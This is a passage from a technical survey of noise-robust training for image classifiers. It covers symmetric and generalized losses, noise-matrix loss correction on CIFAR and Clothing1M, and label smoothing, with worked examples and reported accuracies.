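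The gradients help explain this. A network gives each class a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose it gives the recorded label a probability p of 0.01. The gradient on that label's score has size 1 − p, or 0.99, with cross-entropy, but 2p(1 − p), or about 0.02, with MAE. If the image is a frog mislabelled "ship", the small gradient is useful, because a network that has learned what frogs look like will hardly change its prediction. But the network can also give "ship" a probability of 0.01 for an unusual photograph of a real ship, and MAE's gradient is just as small in that case.

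At the start of training with 100 classes, the model gives each class a probability of about 0.01, so the MAE gradient on the correct class's logit has a size of only about 0.02. With ten classes, it is 0.18. This is probably one reason MAE does badly on CIFAR-100. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, trained a ResNet on CIFAR-100 with its original labels. Its best test accuracy with MAE was 38.29% in 2,000 epochs, while with cross-entropy it reached 39.92% after seven epochs.

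Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, found that MAE failed to converge on CIFAR-100 with 60% noise even when the loss was multiplied by a constant to make up for its small initial gradients. Scaling does not change the relative size of the gradients from different examples. An example at p = 0.5 still gets about 25 times the gradient of one at p = 0.01, so training concentrates on examples that the network already partly gets right.

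### Compromises between the two losses

Zhang and Sabuncu's generalized cross-entropy has a setting, q, that moves between the two losses:

(1 − p^q)/q.

As q approaches 0, this loss becomes cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is half of MAE. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, where p is the probability the model assigns to the given label, so examples with unlikely labels have less influence. The loss is not exactly symmetric, but with ten classes and q = 0.7 its sum over the labels stays between about 11.4 and 12.9, whereas the sum for cross-entropy has no upper limit. In the experiments, a larger q delayed overfitting to the wrong labels but slowed training and lowered accuracy on clean data.

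Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, add a second term to cross-entropy instead. Ordinary cross-entropy treats the recorded label as the truth and the prediction as an approximation to it. Their reverse cross-entropy swaps the two, because with noisy labels the prediction may be closer to the truth. This requires the logarithm of zero, which they replace with a negative constant A. The reverse term then simplifies to −A(1 − p), so it is MAE on a different scale, and the full loss is

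−α log p − βA(1 − p).

The weights α and β are tunable. The table shows how strongly one example pushes up the score of its recorded label. The last column uses Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 settings of α = 0.1, β = 1 and A = −4.

| Probability of recorded label | Cross-entropy | MAE | Generalized, q = 0.7 | Symmetric cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
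| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.37 |

The two compromise losses have different formulas but weight examples similarly. In both, an example whose label the model gives a probability of 0.5 pushes the model about eight times as hard as one at 0.01.

Wang and colleagues designed their loss to help with hard classes as well as wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, a network trained with cross-entropy was over 90% accurate on an easy class but only about 60% on the hardest. Their loss narrowed the range to 75–95%. Cross-entropy also left the network with a confidence of about 0.5 on correctly labelled images of the hardest class, which they take as a sign of insufficient learning. This evidence is weaker, because the best possible confidence under cross-entropy at 40% noise is 0.6.

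Ma and colleagues showed that any loss can be made symmetric by dividing it by its sum over all K labels, since the normalized losses then always add up to 1. However, training can then lower the loss without learning the label. Suppose there are three classes and the recorded label has a probability of 0.2. If the other two have 0.4 each, the normalized cross-entropy is 0.47. If they have 0.79 and 0.01, the larger denominator reduces it to 0.25, although the recorded label is no more probable. (Ma and colleagues also attribute the problem to the denominator, but they say the denominator is largest when the other classes are equally probable, which is actually when it is smallest.) *Active Negative Loss* (2024) also notes that normalized losses underfit on their own.

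Ma and colleagues address this by adding MAE or reverse cross-entropy to normalized cross-entropy. Both added losses depend only on p, the probability the model gives the recorded label. The paper calls normalized cross-entropy "active" because its basic formula has a term only for the recorded label, and MAE "passive" because it also has terms for the other classes. The combination works well in practice, but the distinction depends on how we write the formula, since MAE can also be written as 2 − 2p.

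Subtracting the average loss over all labels is another way to make a loss symmetric. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, apply this to cross-entropy and get

−(score of the recorded label) + (average score of all classes).

Under some natural assumptions, the unhinged loss for more than two classes is provably the only useful convex loss that is symmetric. It gives every example equal influence, however probable the label already is. MAE resists wrong labels by giving them little influence, whereas the unhinged loss resists them by letting correctly classified examples keep their influence and outweigh the wrong labels. A mixture of the two, α-MAE, largely fixes MAE's underfitting on CIFAR-100. With no added noise, accuracy was 16.7% with MAE, 74.0% with the mixture and 77.3% with cross-entropy.

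### Accuracy at different noise rates

Recent work also relaxes the requirement of exact symmetry. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this with losses that limit a quantity called the variation ratio, and proves that a smaller ratio gives better robustness. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) uses asymmetric losses. When an image's possible labels have different weights, these losses only need to be lowest at the most common label.

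Hu and Ma's balanced quadratic function (BQF) has two parts. The first raises the probability of the recorded label and lowers the probabilities of the other classes. The second compares the recorded label with every other class separately. Hu and Ma expect a network that memorizes a wrong label to give unrelated classes more probability too, and the separate comparisons penalize this.

The table gives their test accuracies, in percent, for an eight-layer CNN on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet34 on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise.

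| Loss | CIFAR-10, 0% | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-100, 0% | CIFAR-100, 40% | CIFAR-100, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.4 | 58.1 | 19.2 | 71.4 | 40.0 | 7.8 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 89.3 | 82.3 | 26.3 | 64.6 | 57.5 | 20.8 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 91.3 | 79.4 | 27.6 | 70.6 | 38.8 | 7.9 |
| Normalized cross-entropy | 75.2 | 69.5 | 40.8 | 29.5 | 19.4 | 8.6 |
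| Normalized plus reverse | 91.0 | 85.9 | 54.3 | 68.0 | 58.1 | 25.6 |
| BQF | 91.6 | 87.6 | 64.7 | 71.5 | 64.6 | 29.8 |

At 40% label noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy drops by 32 percentage points with cross-entropy and by 4 with BQF. The networks had the same correct labels to learn from, so most of the 32-point drop must come from how cross-entropy training responds to wrong labels rather than from the smaller number of correct ones.

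A loss's theoretical guarantee does not reliably predict its accuracy. Normalized cross-entropy is exactly symmetric, yet it reaches only 29.5% on CIFAR-100 with no added noise. Generalized cross-entropy has only an approximate guarantee but is far more accurate in the same setting. Symmetric cross-entropy is no better than ordinary cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, probably because it needs a large cross-entropy term to learn 100 classes at all. For that dataset, Wang, Ma and colleagues weighted the cross-entropy term by α = 6 and the reverse cross-entropy term by β = 0.1.

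Progress since 2020 has been modest at moderate rates of symmetric noise, where BQF beats the combination of normalized and reverse cross-entropy by less than two points on CIFAR-10. Progress has been greater for class-conditional noise, and with 40% of this noise on CIFAR-100, BQF reached 60.3% accuracy, compared with 42.1% for the older combination.

### Mistakes made by people

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid online workers to relabel the CIFAR training images. The resulting datasets, CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, contain human mistakes that can be checked against the original labels. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image. Individual workers were wrong about 17% to 18% of the time, and a majority vote reduced this to 9%. Wei and colleagues also made a "worst" set by choosing a wrong label whenever any of the three workers had given one,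 so 40.2% of its labels are wrong. The mistakes in this set are human, but the way they were selected is artificial. For CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each image, and 40.2% of the labels differ from the originals.

People mostly confused similar classes, such as trucks and automobiles, and their mistakes depended on the individual image as well as its class. For a few CIFAR-100 classes, including pine trees and streetcars, the most common label was wrong. Even the theorem for class-conditional noise gives no guarantee for these images, because it requires the correct label to be more common than any other.

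In Hu and Ma's experiments, the newer losses had a smaller advantage over cross-entropy when the wrong labels were human mistakes than when they were random. On the worst set of CIFAR-10N, accuracy was 61.8% with cross-entropy and 81.8% with BQF, a gap of 20 points, compared with nearly 30 at 40% symmetric noise. On CIFAR-100N, accuracy was 49.7% with cross-entropy and 59.8% with BQF, and the gap shrank from about 25 points to 10. Cross-entropy did better with human mistakes than with random ones, and BQF did worse.

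Still, changing the loss can help more than collecting extra labels. On CIFAR-10N, BQF reached 88.9% with one worker's labels, while cross-entropy reached 85.1% with the majority vote of three workers. The benefit was smaller on Clothing1M, a set of a million images from shopping websites, about 38% of them mislabeled, where cross-entropy reached 68.0% and the best of Hu and Ma's losses reached 70.0%. Wang, Ma and colleagues had reported a similar gain in 2019, from 68.8% to 71.0%.

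### Memorizing with a tolerant loss

The symmetric-loss theorem describes an average over all the labels that each image could have received, but a training set usually has only one label per image. If a network assigns a probability of 1 to every recorded label, including the wrong ones, its MAE on the training set is zero, the lowest possible value. A network large enough to interpolate can therefore minimize a noise-tolerant loss by memorizing, just as it can with cross-entropy.

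Ghosh and colleagues prove a result for finite training sets, but it requires the set of classifiers to have a finite VC dimension. For two classes, the VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Like Angluin and Laird's sample bound, the result gives no useful guarantee for a network that can fit any labelling of its training set.

In practice, training may never reach the solution that memorizes everything, and this protects the network. When the network gives a wrong label a probability of 0.001, MAE produces a gradient of only 0.002 on its logit, about 500 times smaller than with cross-entropy. Such weak gradients make wrong labels slow to memorize, just as they make hard examples slow to learn. Ma and colleagues saw no overfitting with MAE or normalized cross-entropy at noise rates from 20% to 80%, while cross-entropy networks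 began to overfit after about 25 epochs at 60% noise.

Losses with stronger gradients offer less protection. Hu and Ma found that accuracy with generalized cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 rose quickly, then levelled off or fell in several noisy settings. Zhang and Sabuncu tested a small CNN on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise and no data augmentation, which makes memorizing easier. After 100 epochs, accuracy was 62.4% with ordinary cross-entropy, 64.8% with generalized cross-entropy and 74.3% with MAE.

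The training schedule can matter more than the loss. Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 under two schedules, one in which the learning rate fell gradually and one in which it stayed constant for 95% of training and then dropped to a tenth. At 40% class-conditional noise, switching from the first schedule to the second raised the accuracy of the unhinged loss from 42.6% to 64.8% and that of α-MAE from 42.0% to 65.0%. At 80% symmetric noise, it raised the accuracy of generalized cross-entropy from 21.5% to 38.5%. The theorem applies equally to a given loss under either schedule. The gradual schedule probably does worse because it spends much longer at low learning rates, which let a network make the small adjustments needed to fit individual labels.

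Results for cross-entropy itself vary just as widely. With eight-layer CNNs on CIFAR-10 and 40% symmetric noise, its accuracy was 60.3% in Ma and colleagues' experiments and 69.7% when Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned the weight decay. Wang, Ma and colleagues reported 78.7% with a higher initial learning rate and 50 times as much weight decay as Ma and colleagues used. Zhang and Sabuncu reported 81.9% with a ResNet34 at the epoch with the best validation accuracy. Generalized cross-entropy beat cross-entropy by 23 points in Ma and colleagues' experiments but by only 4 to 5 points in the other three. Stronger regularization or early stopping can therefore provide much of the apparent benefit of a tolerant loss.

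Like data augmentation, a loss that makes labels harder to fit should move the double descent peak to larger networks. These experiments do not test this prediction, because they keep the network size fixed for each dataset and loss.

Other methods directly use the fact that networks usually learn shared patterns before they memorize exceptions. Early-learning regularization, proposed by Liu and others in 2020, keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each training image and penalizes later predictions that depart from it. If the network at first classifies a mislabelled frog as a frog, the penalty discourages it from later switching to "ship". Small-loss selection trains only on the examples with the lowest losses, assuming that their labels are probably correct. In a version called Co-teaching, two networks select examples for each other, so that neither simply reinforces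 its own mistakes. Zhang and Sabuncu's truncated loss similarly drops examples whose recorded labels have a probability below 0.5, repeating the selection after an initial period of training. At 40% class-conditional noise on CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of generalized cross-entropy from 76.7% to 82.3%. Like the filters for web data, selection can also discard unusual images with correct labels, and it keeps any wrong labels that the network learns early.

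## Correcting the loss with an estimated noise matrix

Noise-tolerant losses treat all labeling mistakes alike, but in most datasets some mistakes are much more common than others. If we know the noise matrix T, we can adjust the loss for each type of mistake. Researchers often test this on Clothing1M, the set of a million shopping photographs on which the newer losses gained only about two points.

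Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2015) introduced the dataset in *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification*. They assigned each photograph to one of 14 classes by looking for keywords in the seller's text, and discarded it if the text matched more than one class. They also corrected 72,409 labels by hand, giving 47,570 clean images for training, 14,313 for validation and 10,526 for testing. Only 61.54% of the keyword labels agreed with the corrected ones. The mistakes follow patterns. For example, about 62% of the sweaters were labelled "knitwear" and only 11% "sweater".

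### An unbiased loss for two classes

With two classes, correcting the loss means solving two equations. Let a be the chance that a positive example gets a negative label, and b the chance of the opposite mistake. For a given prediction, let L₊ and L₋ be its losses under a positive and a negative label. We want corrected losses C₊ and C₋ whose average over the possible noisy labels equals the loss for the true label:

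(1 − a)C₊ + aC₋ = L₊

bC₊ + (1 − b)C₋ = L₋.

Solving for C₊ gives

C₊ = ((1 − b)L₊ − aL₋) / (1 − a − b),

and C₋ has the same form with the classes exchanged. This is the unbiased loss that Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) proposed in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. It uses the same inversion as the correction for statistical queries, and it also works for human judgements about which of two answers is better.

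Suppose both flip rates are 0.2 and the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.74. The cross-entropy loss is 0.30 for that label and 1.35 for the opposite one. The corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 1.35)/0.6, or −0.05. If the opposite label had been recorded, the corrected loss would be 1.70. If the label with probability 0.74 is the true one, the corrected loss averages 0.8 × (−0.05) + 0.2 × 1.70 = 0.30 over the random flips, which equals the cross-entropy loss for the true label.

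Natarajan and colleagues prove that minimizing the corrected loss on noisy labels produces a model whose clean loss is close to the lowest its class can reach. Their bound on the gap grows with the flexibility of the class and with 1/(1 − a − b), so, like Angluin and Laird's bound, it is not useful for an interpolating network.

They also propose a simpler method that only reweights the examples. Positive labels get weight (1 + a − b)/2 and negative labels get (1 − a + b)/2. If 40% of positives have negative labels and no negatives have positive labels, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, because a negative label is then less trustworthy. If the two flip rates are equal, the weights are equal too, and the method changes nothing.

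### Backward and forward correction

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) extended the unbiased loss to many classes in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*. Their backward correction multiplies the list of losses for the K possible labels by the inverse of T, which solves K equations instead of two. If two classes have similar rows in T, the inverse contains large numbers and training can become unstable.

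Their forward correction changes the predictions instead. The network predicts the true class, and T converts this into a prediction of the recorded label. If p_i is the predicted probability of true class i, the loss for a recorded label j is

−log(T_1j p_1 + T_2j p_2 + … + T_Kj p_K).

Take three classes with the following invented noise matrix.

| True class | Recorded as jacket | Recorded as windbreaker | Recorded as dress |
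|---|---|---|---|
| Jacket | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Windbreaker | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Dress | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Suppose the network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.8 for jacket, 0.1 for windbreaker and 0.1 for dress, but its label is "windbreaker". The predicted probability of that label is

0.8 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.325.

The corrected loss is 1.12, compared with 2.30 for ordinary cross-entropy. The gradient that pushes up the windbreaker score shrinks from 0.90 to about 0.15, because the image is probably a jacket mislabeled as a windbreaker, which is a common mistake. If the label were "dress", the corrected loss would be 2.41, slightly higher than without correction, because jackets are never labeled "dress".

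With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, forward correction leads to the same best prediction as training on clean labels. Backward correction is stronger in theory, because its loss, averaged over the label noise, equals the clean-label loss for every prediction. Forward correction still usually did better in experiments, probably because it avoids inverting the noise matrix T.

Correction helps most when a wrong label is more common than the right one. On CIFAR-100, Patrini and colleagues changed 60% of each class's labels to that of one similar class. Cross-entropy reached 17.1% accuracy, while forward correction with the true noise matrix reached 68.4%, almost the same as without noise. With 20% symmetric noise, correction raised accuracy only from 57.9% to 64.0%.

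### Estimating the matrix

A dataset usually comes without its noise matrix. If we have a sample with both clean and noisy labels, we can estimate the matrix by counting how often each true class has each recorded label. Patrini and colleagues did this for Clothing1M.

They also estimated T from noisy labels alone, using anchor points, which are examples that certainly belong to one class. For an image that is certainly a jacket, the probabilities of the possible recorded labels are exactly the jacket row of T. The procedure has three steps:

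1. Train a network on the noisy labels with an ordinary loss.
2. For each class, find the image to which the network gives the highest probability of that label (or one near the top, to avoid outliers).
3. Use the network's predicted probabilities for that image as the class's row of T.

Estimating the noise matrix from a network's predicted probabilities requires those probabilities to be accurate. A network that has memorized its training labels gives almost every one a probability near 1, so the estimated matrix would show hardly any noise.

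With the estimated matrix, accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 60% noise fell from 68.4% to 15.9%, which is lower than with no correction. The procedure probably chose anchor points from the wrong classes. If 60% of beavers have the label "dolphin" but only 40% of dolphins do, the image most likely to have that label is a beaver.

Confident learning also needs only noisy labels, and researchers later used it to find errors in standard test sets. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) starts with predictions for each example from a network that did not train on it, which limits the effect of memorization. The threshold for each class is the average predicted probability of that class among examples labeled as that class. An example counts as a confident member of a class if its predicted probability for that class reaches the threshold. If several classes qualify, the example is assigned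 to the most probable one.

For example, suppose 1,000 images have the label "knitwear". The network classifies 300 of them as knitwear and 100 as sweaters with high confidence, and the rest with low confidence. Scaling the high-confidence counts up to 1,000 gives 750 knitwear images and 250 sweaters. If the same steps give 125 knitwear images and 375 sweaters for 500 images labelled "sweater", the dataset has about 625 sweaters. Of these, 250 have the label "knitwear", so the entry of T for sweaters labelled "knitwear" is 250/625 = 0.40.

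The separate thresholds help when a network is overconfident about one class. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every label error and recovers T, up to rounding, even when the probabilities contain some error. They then usually remove the suspicious examples and retrain, instead of correcting the loss.

Anchor points and confident learning assume that each label is more likely for its own class than for any other. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) makes the same assumption. Clothing1M violates it, because 62% of sweaters are labeled "knitwear" but only 42% of actual knitwear is. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) found 149 correct and 1,185 wrong labels in one Clothing1M class, which matches the figures for sweaters. Most methods for detecting wrong labels did no better than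 chance in that class.

### Accuracy on Clothing1M

Patrini and colleagues trained a ResNet50 that had already learned from ImageNet. The table gives its accuracy on the clean test images.

| Training labels and loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 million noisy, cross-entropy | 68.9% |
| 1 million noisy, backward correction | 69.1% |
| 1 million noisy, forward correction | 69.8% |
| About 50,000 clean, cross-entropy | 75.2% |
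| 1 million noisy with forward correction, then about 50,000 clean | 80.4% |

Correction added less than one percentage point, even though the matrix came from clean labels. If the checked sample is representative, the noisy set contains about 615,000 correct labels, yet the network did better with about 50,000 clean ones. A shortage of correct labels therefore can't explain the low accuracy. The clean run also used data augmentation and stronger weight decay, so the comparison is not exact.

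The 80.4% result is also weak evidence for forward correction. To save time, Patrini and colleagues did not try training with ordinary cross-entropy on the noisy labels before the clean ones, so we can't tell how much the correction contributed.

More recent results also depend heavily on clean labels. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) reports 80.2% with a method that uses clean examples to learn how to correct the noisy labels. This is about the same as the 2016 result, which came from training directly on the clean images. In a comparison in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026), the best method was DivideMix, which treats images with suspicious labels as unlabelled, at 74.8%.

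### Fitting every label under a corrected loss

Either correction can fail even when T is exactly right, if the network can memorize its labels. For a long time, researchers blamed the weak results mainly on poor estimates of T. The table shows the losses for one example with two classes and a noise rate of 0.2.

| Probability of recorded label | Cross-entropy | Backward correction | Forward correction |
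|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 6.14 | 1.58 |
| 0.74 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −1.52 | 0.23 |
| 0.9999 | 0.00 | −3.07 | 0.22 |

The backward-corrected loss falls without limit as the network becomes more confident in the recorded label. The correction is unbiased only for a prediction that does not depend on which label was recorded. In the earlier example, the loss of 1.70 for one label offsets the loss of −0.05 for the other. A network that memorizes the recorded label gets the low loss every time, so the higher loss never offsets it.

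*Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (2020) links such negative losses to overfitting in several related problems. One remedy is to stop the average loss from going below zero, as *SIGUA* (2018) does in its non-negative backward correction. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026) takes the absolute value of terms that could become negative. The resulting estimate is biased, but the bias disappears as the dataset grows.

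In this example, the forward-corrected loss has a minimum of −log 0.8, or 0.22, which it reaches when the network is certain of the recorded label. Feng and colleagues prove that, for any single example, the loss is lowest when the network is certain of the class most likely to produce the recorded label. Under symmetric noise, that class is always the recorded one. The jacket labelled "windbreaker" has a loss of 0.22 if the network is certain it is a windbreaker, and 1.20 if the network is certain it is a jacket.

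Feng and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the true noise matrix. With forward correction, accuracy rose above that of uncorrected training, then fell to the same level as training continued. *Dirichlet-based Per-Sample Weighting by Transition Matrix for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) also found that networks trained with the true matrix memorized noisy labels on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise.

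Under other types of noise, a network that memorizes with forward correction can predict labels that differ from the recorded ones. In Clothing1M, the label "knitwear" is more likely for a sweater than for any other class of item, and the label "sweater" is more likely for knitwear than for a sweater (26% against 11%). A network that minimized the loss for each image separately would therefore predict "sweater" for sweaters and knitwear labeled "knitwear", and "knitwear" for those labeled "sweater". This would raise the share of sweaters classified correctly from 11% to 62%, but lower the share of knitwear from 42% to 26%.

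Memorization is less harmful when the same image has several labels. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) proves that loss correction is likely to help with examples that appear many times with independent noisy labels, but often fails with rare examples. Feng and colleagues found that the accuracy of forward correction rose steadily as they increased the labels per image from one to ten.

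Training only part of the network can also help. Feng and colleagues froze a pretrained network and trained only a linear classifier on its features, using forward correction and Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. On CIFAR-10 with a nominal 80% symmetric noise, this reached 85.6% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for ordinary forward correction. On Clothing1M, it reached only 61.9%, below plain cross-entropy. Training the whole pretrained network raised this to 72.2%, but Mixup without a noise matrix reached 71.3%, so little of the gain seems to come from the correction.

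In *Label Noise*, Toner and Storkey (2023) propose a minimum for the training loss. With two classes and 40% symmetric noise, a perfect classifier has an average forward-corrected loss of 0.673, because it can't predict which labels are wrong. A network that memorizes the labels can reduce the loss to 0.511. A training loss below 0.673 is therefore a sign of overfitting. Their method reverses the direction of training whenever a batch's average loss falls below the minimum. It needs only a rough estimate of the noise rate, and they report that it makes training much more robust in a range of settings.

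### When noisy labels cannot reveal the matrix

More noisy data doesn't always make it possible to find T. Suppose no style of knitted top has more than a 55% chance of the label "sweater", and for one style the chance is 30%. All the other labels are "knitwear". At least two explanations fit these data equally well:

- Every label is correct, and the styles are ambiguous. Only 30% of tops in that style are sweaters, so the best guess is "knitwear".
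- Sellers label 45% of sweaters as knitwear and never make the opposite mistake. Then 0.30/0.55, or about 55%, of tops in that style are sweaters, so the best guess is "sweater".

T cannot be identified here because different matrices produce exactly the same noisy data. If we assume that anchor points exist, the style with a 55% chance must consist entirely of sweaters, so the second explanation is right. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that the best classifier generally cannot be identified without knowledge of the noise. The only exception is a problem with two equally common classes.

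The noise matrix is harder to estimate when the noise depends on the instance. With 14 classes, class-conditional noise requires estimating 196 entries. Under instance-dependent noise, each entry becomes a function of the image, as *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) explains for the general case. One label per image provides very little information about that image's own matrix. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), methods that estimate a single matrix did much worse with instance-dependent noise than with symmetric noise.

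Researchers therefore add assumptions about how the noise varies. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that similar images have similar matrices. *Part-dependent Label Noise* (2020) builds each image's matrix as a weighted mixture of matrices for its parts, and learns the part matrices from anchor points. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) proves that a version of the matrix is identifiable if we can isolate the image features that influence labeling mistakes. Noisy labels alone can't confirm that such assumptions hold.

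Extra data can help, such as a clean subset or a score for how likely each label is to be correct. Xiao and colleagues used their clean subset to train a second network that estimates how likely each image is to be mislabelled. For two clear photographs of T-shirts, it estimated a 91% and an 82% chance that the label was correct. For two T-shirts that looked like chiffon tops, the figures were 24% and 31%.

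On Clothing1M, an older network trained on both clean and noisy labels reached 75.3% accuracy without a noise model, 76.2% with a single noise matrix and 78.2% with this image-dependent model. When Xiao and colleagues added class-conditional noise to CIFAR-10, the image-dependent model did no better than a single matrix. This suggests that its advantage on Clothing1M came from modeling label errors that depend on the image.

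## Label smoothing and distillation on noisy labels

Label smoothing changes the training labels instead of the loss, and it needs only one number, the strength α, rather than the estimate of the noise matrix that loss correction needs. It replaces each label with a soft target, a set of probabilities over the K classes. The recorded class gets 1 − α + α/K, and every other class gets α/K.

With ten classes and α = 0.1, label smoothing gives the recorded class a target of 0.91 and each other class a target of 0.01. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities equal these targets, which happens when the recorded class's score is log(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, above each of the others. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as this gap grows, so training widens it without limit.

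Label smoothing limits a network's confidence but does not stop it from fitting wrong labels. If a network gives "ship" a probability of 0.91 for a frog labelled "ship", it has reached the lowest possible smoothed loss for that image and still misclassifies it.

### A method that seems to add noise

If we replace 10% of the labels with a class drawn at random from all ten, the loss averaged over the random draws is exactly the smoothed loss with α = 0.1. Smoothing therefore looks like extra symmetric noise. If 20% of the labels are already wrong, smoothing lowers the right class's average share from 0.80 to 0.73 and raises each wrong class's share from 0.022 to 0.03, so the right class still leads, but by less.

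Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, compared this with backward correction. For symmetric noise, let a = ηK/(K − 1). The two losses are

smoothing: (1 − α) × loss for the recorded label + α × average loss over all labels

backward correction: (loss for the recorded label − a × average loss over all labels) / (1 − a).

We might expect smoothing to do harm, because it adds the average loss that backward correction subtracts, and backward correction has a proof behind it. Lukasik and colleagues tested this by replacing 20% of the training labels with random ones. The table gives accuracy on clean test images with α = 0.1. Both corrections also used a strength of 0.1, about half the real noise level.

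| Data and network | Cross-entropy | Smoothing | Forward correction | Backward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 80.8% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 57.1% | 60.7% | 61.3% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 54.9% | 59.0% | 60.0% | 52.3% |

Smoothing helped in every row. On both datasets, strengths well above the noise rate helped more, and at high strengths the corrections generally reached the best accuracy. On ImageNet, the gain from smoothing was small, from 70.9% to 71.6%, while forward correction reached 73.4%. The best strength also depends on the task. In *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026), a language model trained on noisy labels to predict sentence difficulty did best at α = 0.1 and worse at 0.15 or above.

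### Smoothing as shrinkage

Without smoothing, the ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 predicted the true class for 39.9% of the mislabelled training images and the recorded wrong class for 17.9%. With α = 0.2, these figures were 53.0% and 8.3%. Smoothing therefore reduced memorization, but even without it the network had memorized fewer than a fifth of its wrong labels, so these experiments are not evidence about networks that interpolate.

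Lukasik and colleagues attribute the benefit to shrinkage. The average loss over all labels does not depend on which label was recorded, so it works like a penalty. For a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, they prove that this penalty is lowest when every weight is zero, so smoothing pulls the weights towards zero much as weight decay does. In their small example with two clouds of points, flipping 5% of the labels in one cloud moved the boundary towards that cloud, and either smoothing or weight decay moved it back.

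Shrinkage alone does not explain the benefit of smoothing, however. Lukasik and colleagues' formula for a linear classifier with squared loss shows that smoothing multiplies every difference between two class scores by 1 − α. The order of the scores stays the same, so the predicted classes don't change, and any double descent peak in that classifier's error rate would keep the same height. The benefit must come from how smoothing interacts with cross-entropy, but Lukasik and colleagues do not give a full theory of this.

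Nakkiran and colleagues trained translation models with 10% label smoothing and no added label noise, and these models still had a peak in test loss. Soft targets alone therefore do not remove the peak.

### Negative smoothing

*To Smooth or Not?* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2021) allows α to be negative. With three classes and α = −0.3, the recorded class gets a target of 1.2 and the other two get −0.1 each. These targets are no longer probabilities, but the loss is still easy to calculate.

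Their argument is that label noise already smooths the labels on average, so at high noise rates we should undo some smoothing instead of adding more. If α₀ is the best strength for clean labels, the best strength under symmetric noise is

((K − 1)α₀ − Kη) / ((K − 1) − Kη).

With ten classes and α₀ = 0.1, this is zero at a noise rate of 9%, positive below that rate and negative above it. At 40% noise it is −0.62. If α₀ is zero, the formula gives exactly the targets of backward correction.

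The table compares the best results from their experiments with symmetric noise.

| Data and noise rate | No smoothing | Best positive α | Best negative α |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0% | 91.4% | 93.1% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 85.1% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 80.4% | 82.1% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 75.3% | 74.2% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 48.0% | 54.3% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 38.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% |

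At 0% and 20% noise, the best negative α was at most half a point ahead of the best positive one. At 40% and 60%, it was ahead by two to five points, which fits the argument that negative smoothing is more useful at high noise rates. At 20% noise, Lukasik and colleagues found that backward correction, a form of negative smoothing, did worse than plain cross-entropy at low strengths and better at high ones.

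The theory does not predict the size of the best strength. On CIFAR-10 the best α without noise was −0.4, for which the formula gives about −1.5 at 40% noise. The best result came at −6, the most negative value tested. A likely reason becomes visible if we rearrange the smoothed loss as

cross-entropy − α × unhinged loss.

At α = −6, training minimizes cross-entropy plus six times the unhinged loss. The unhinged loss is symmetric, so a large multiple of it outweighs the part of the loss that the noise distorts.

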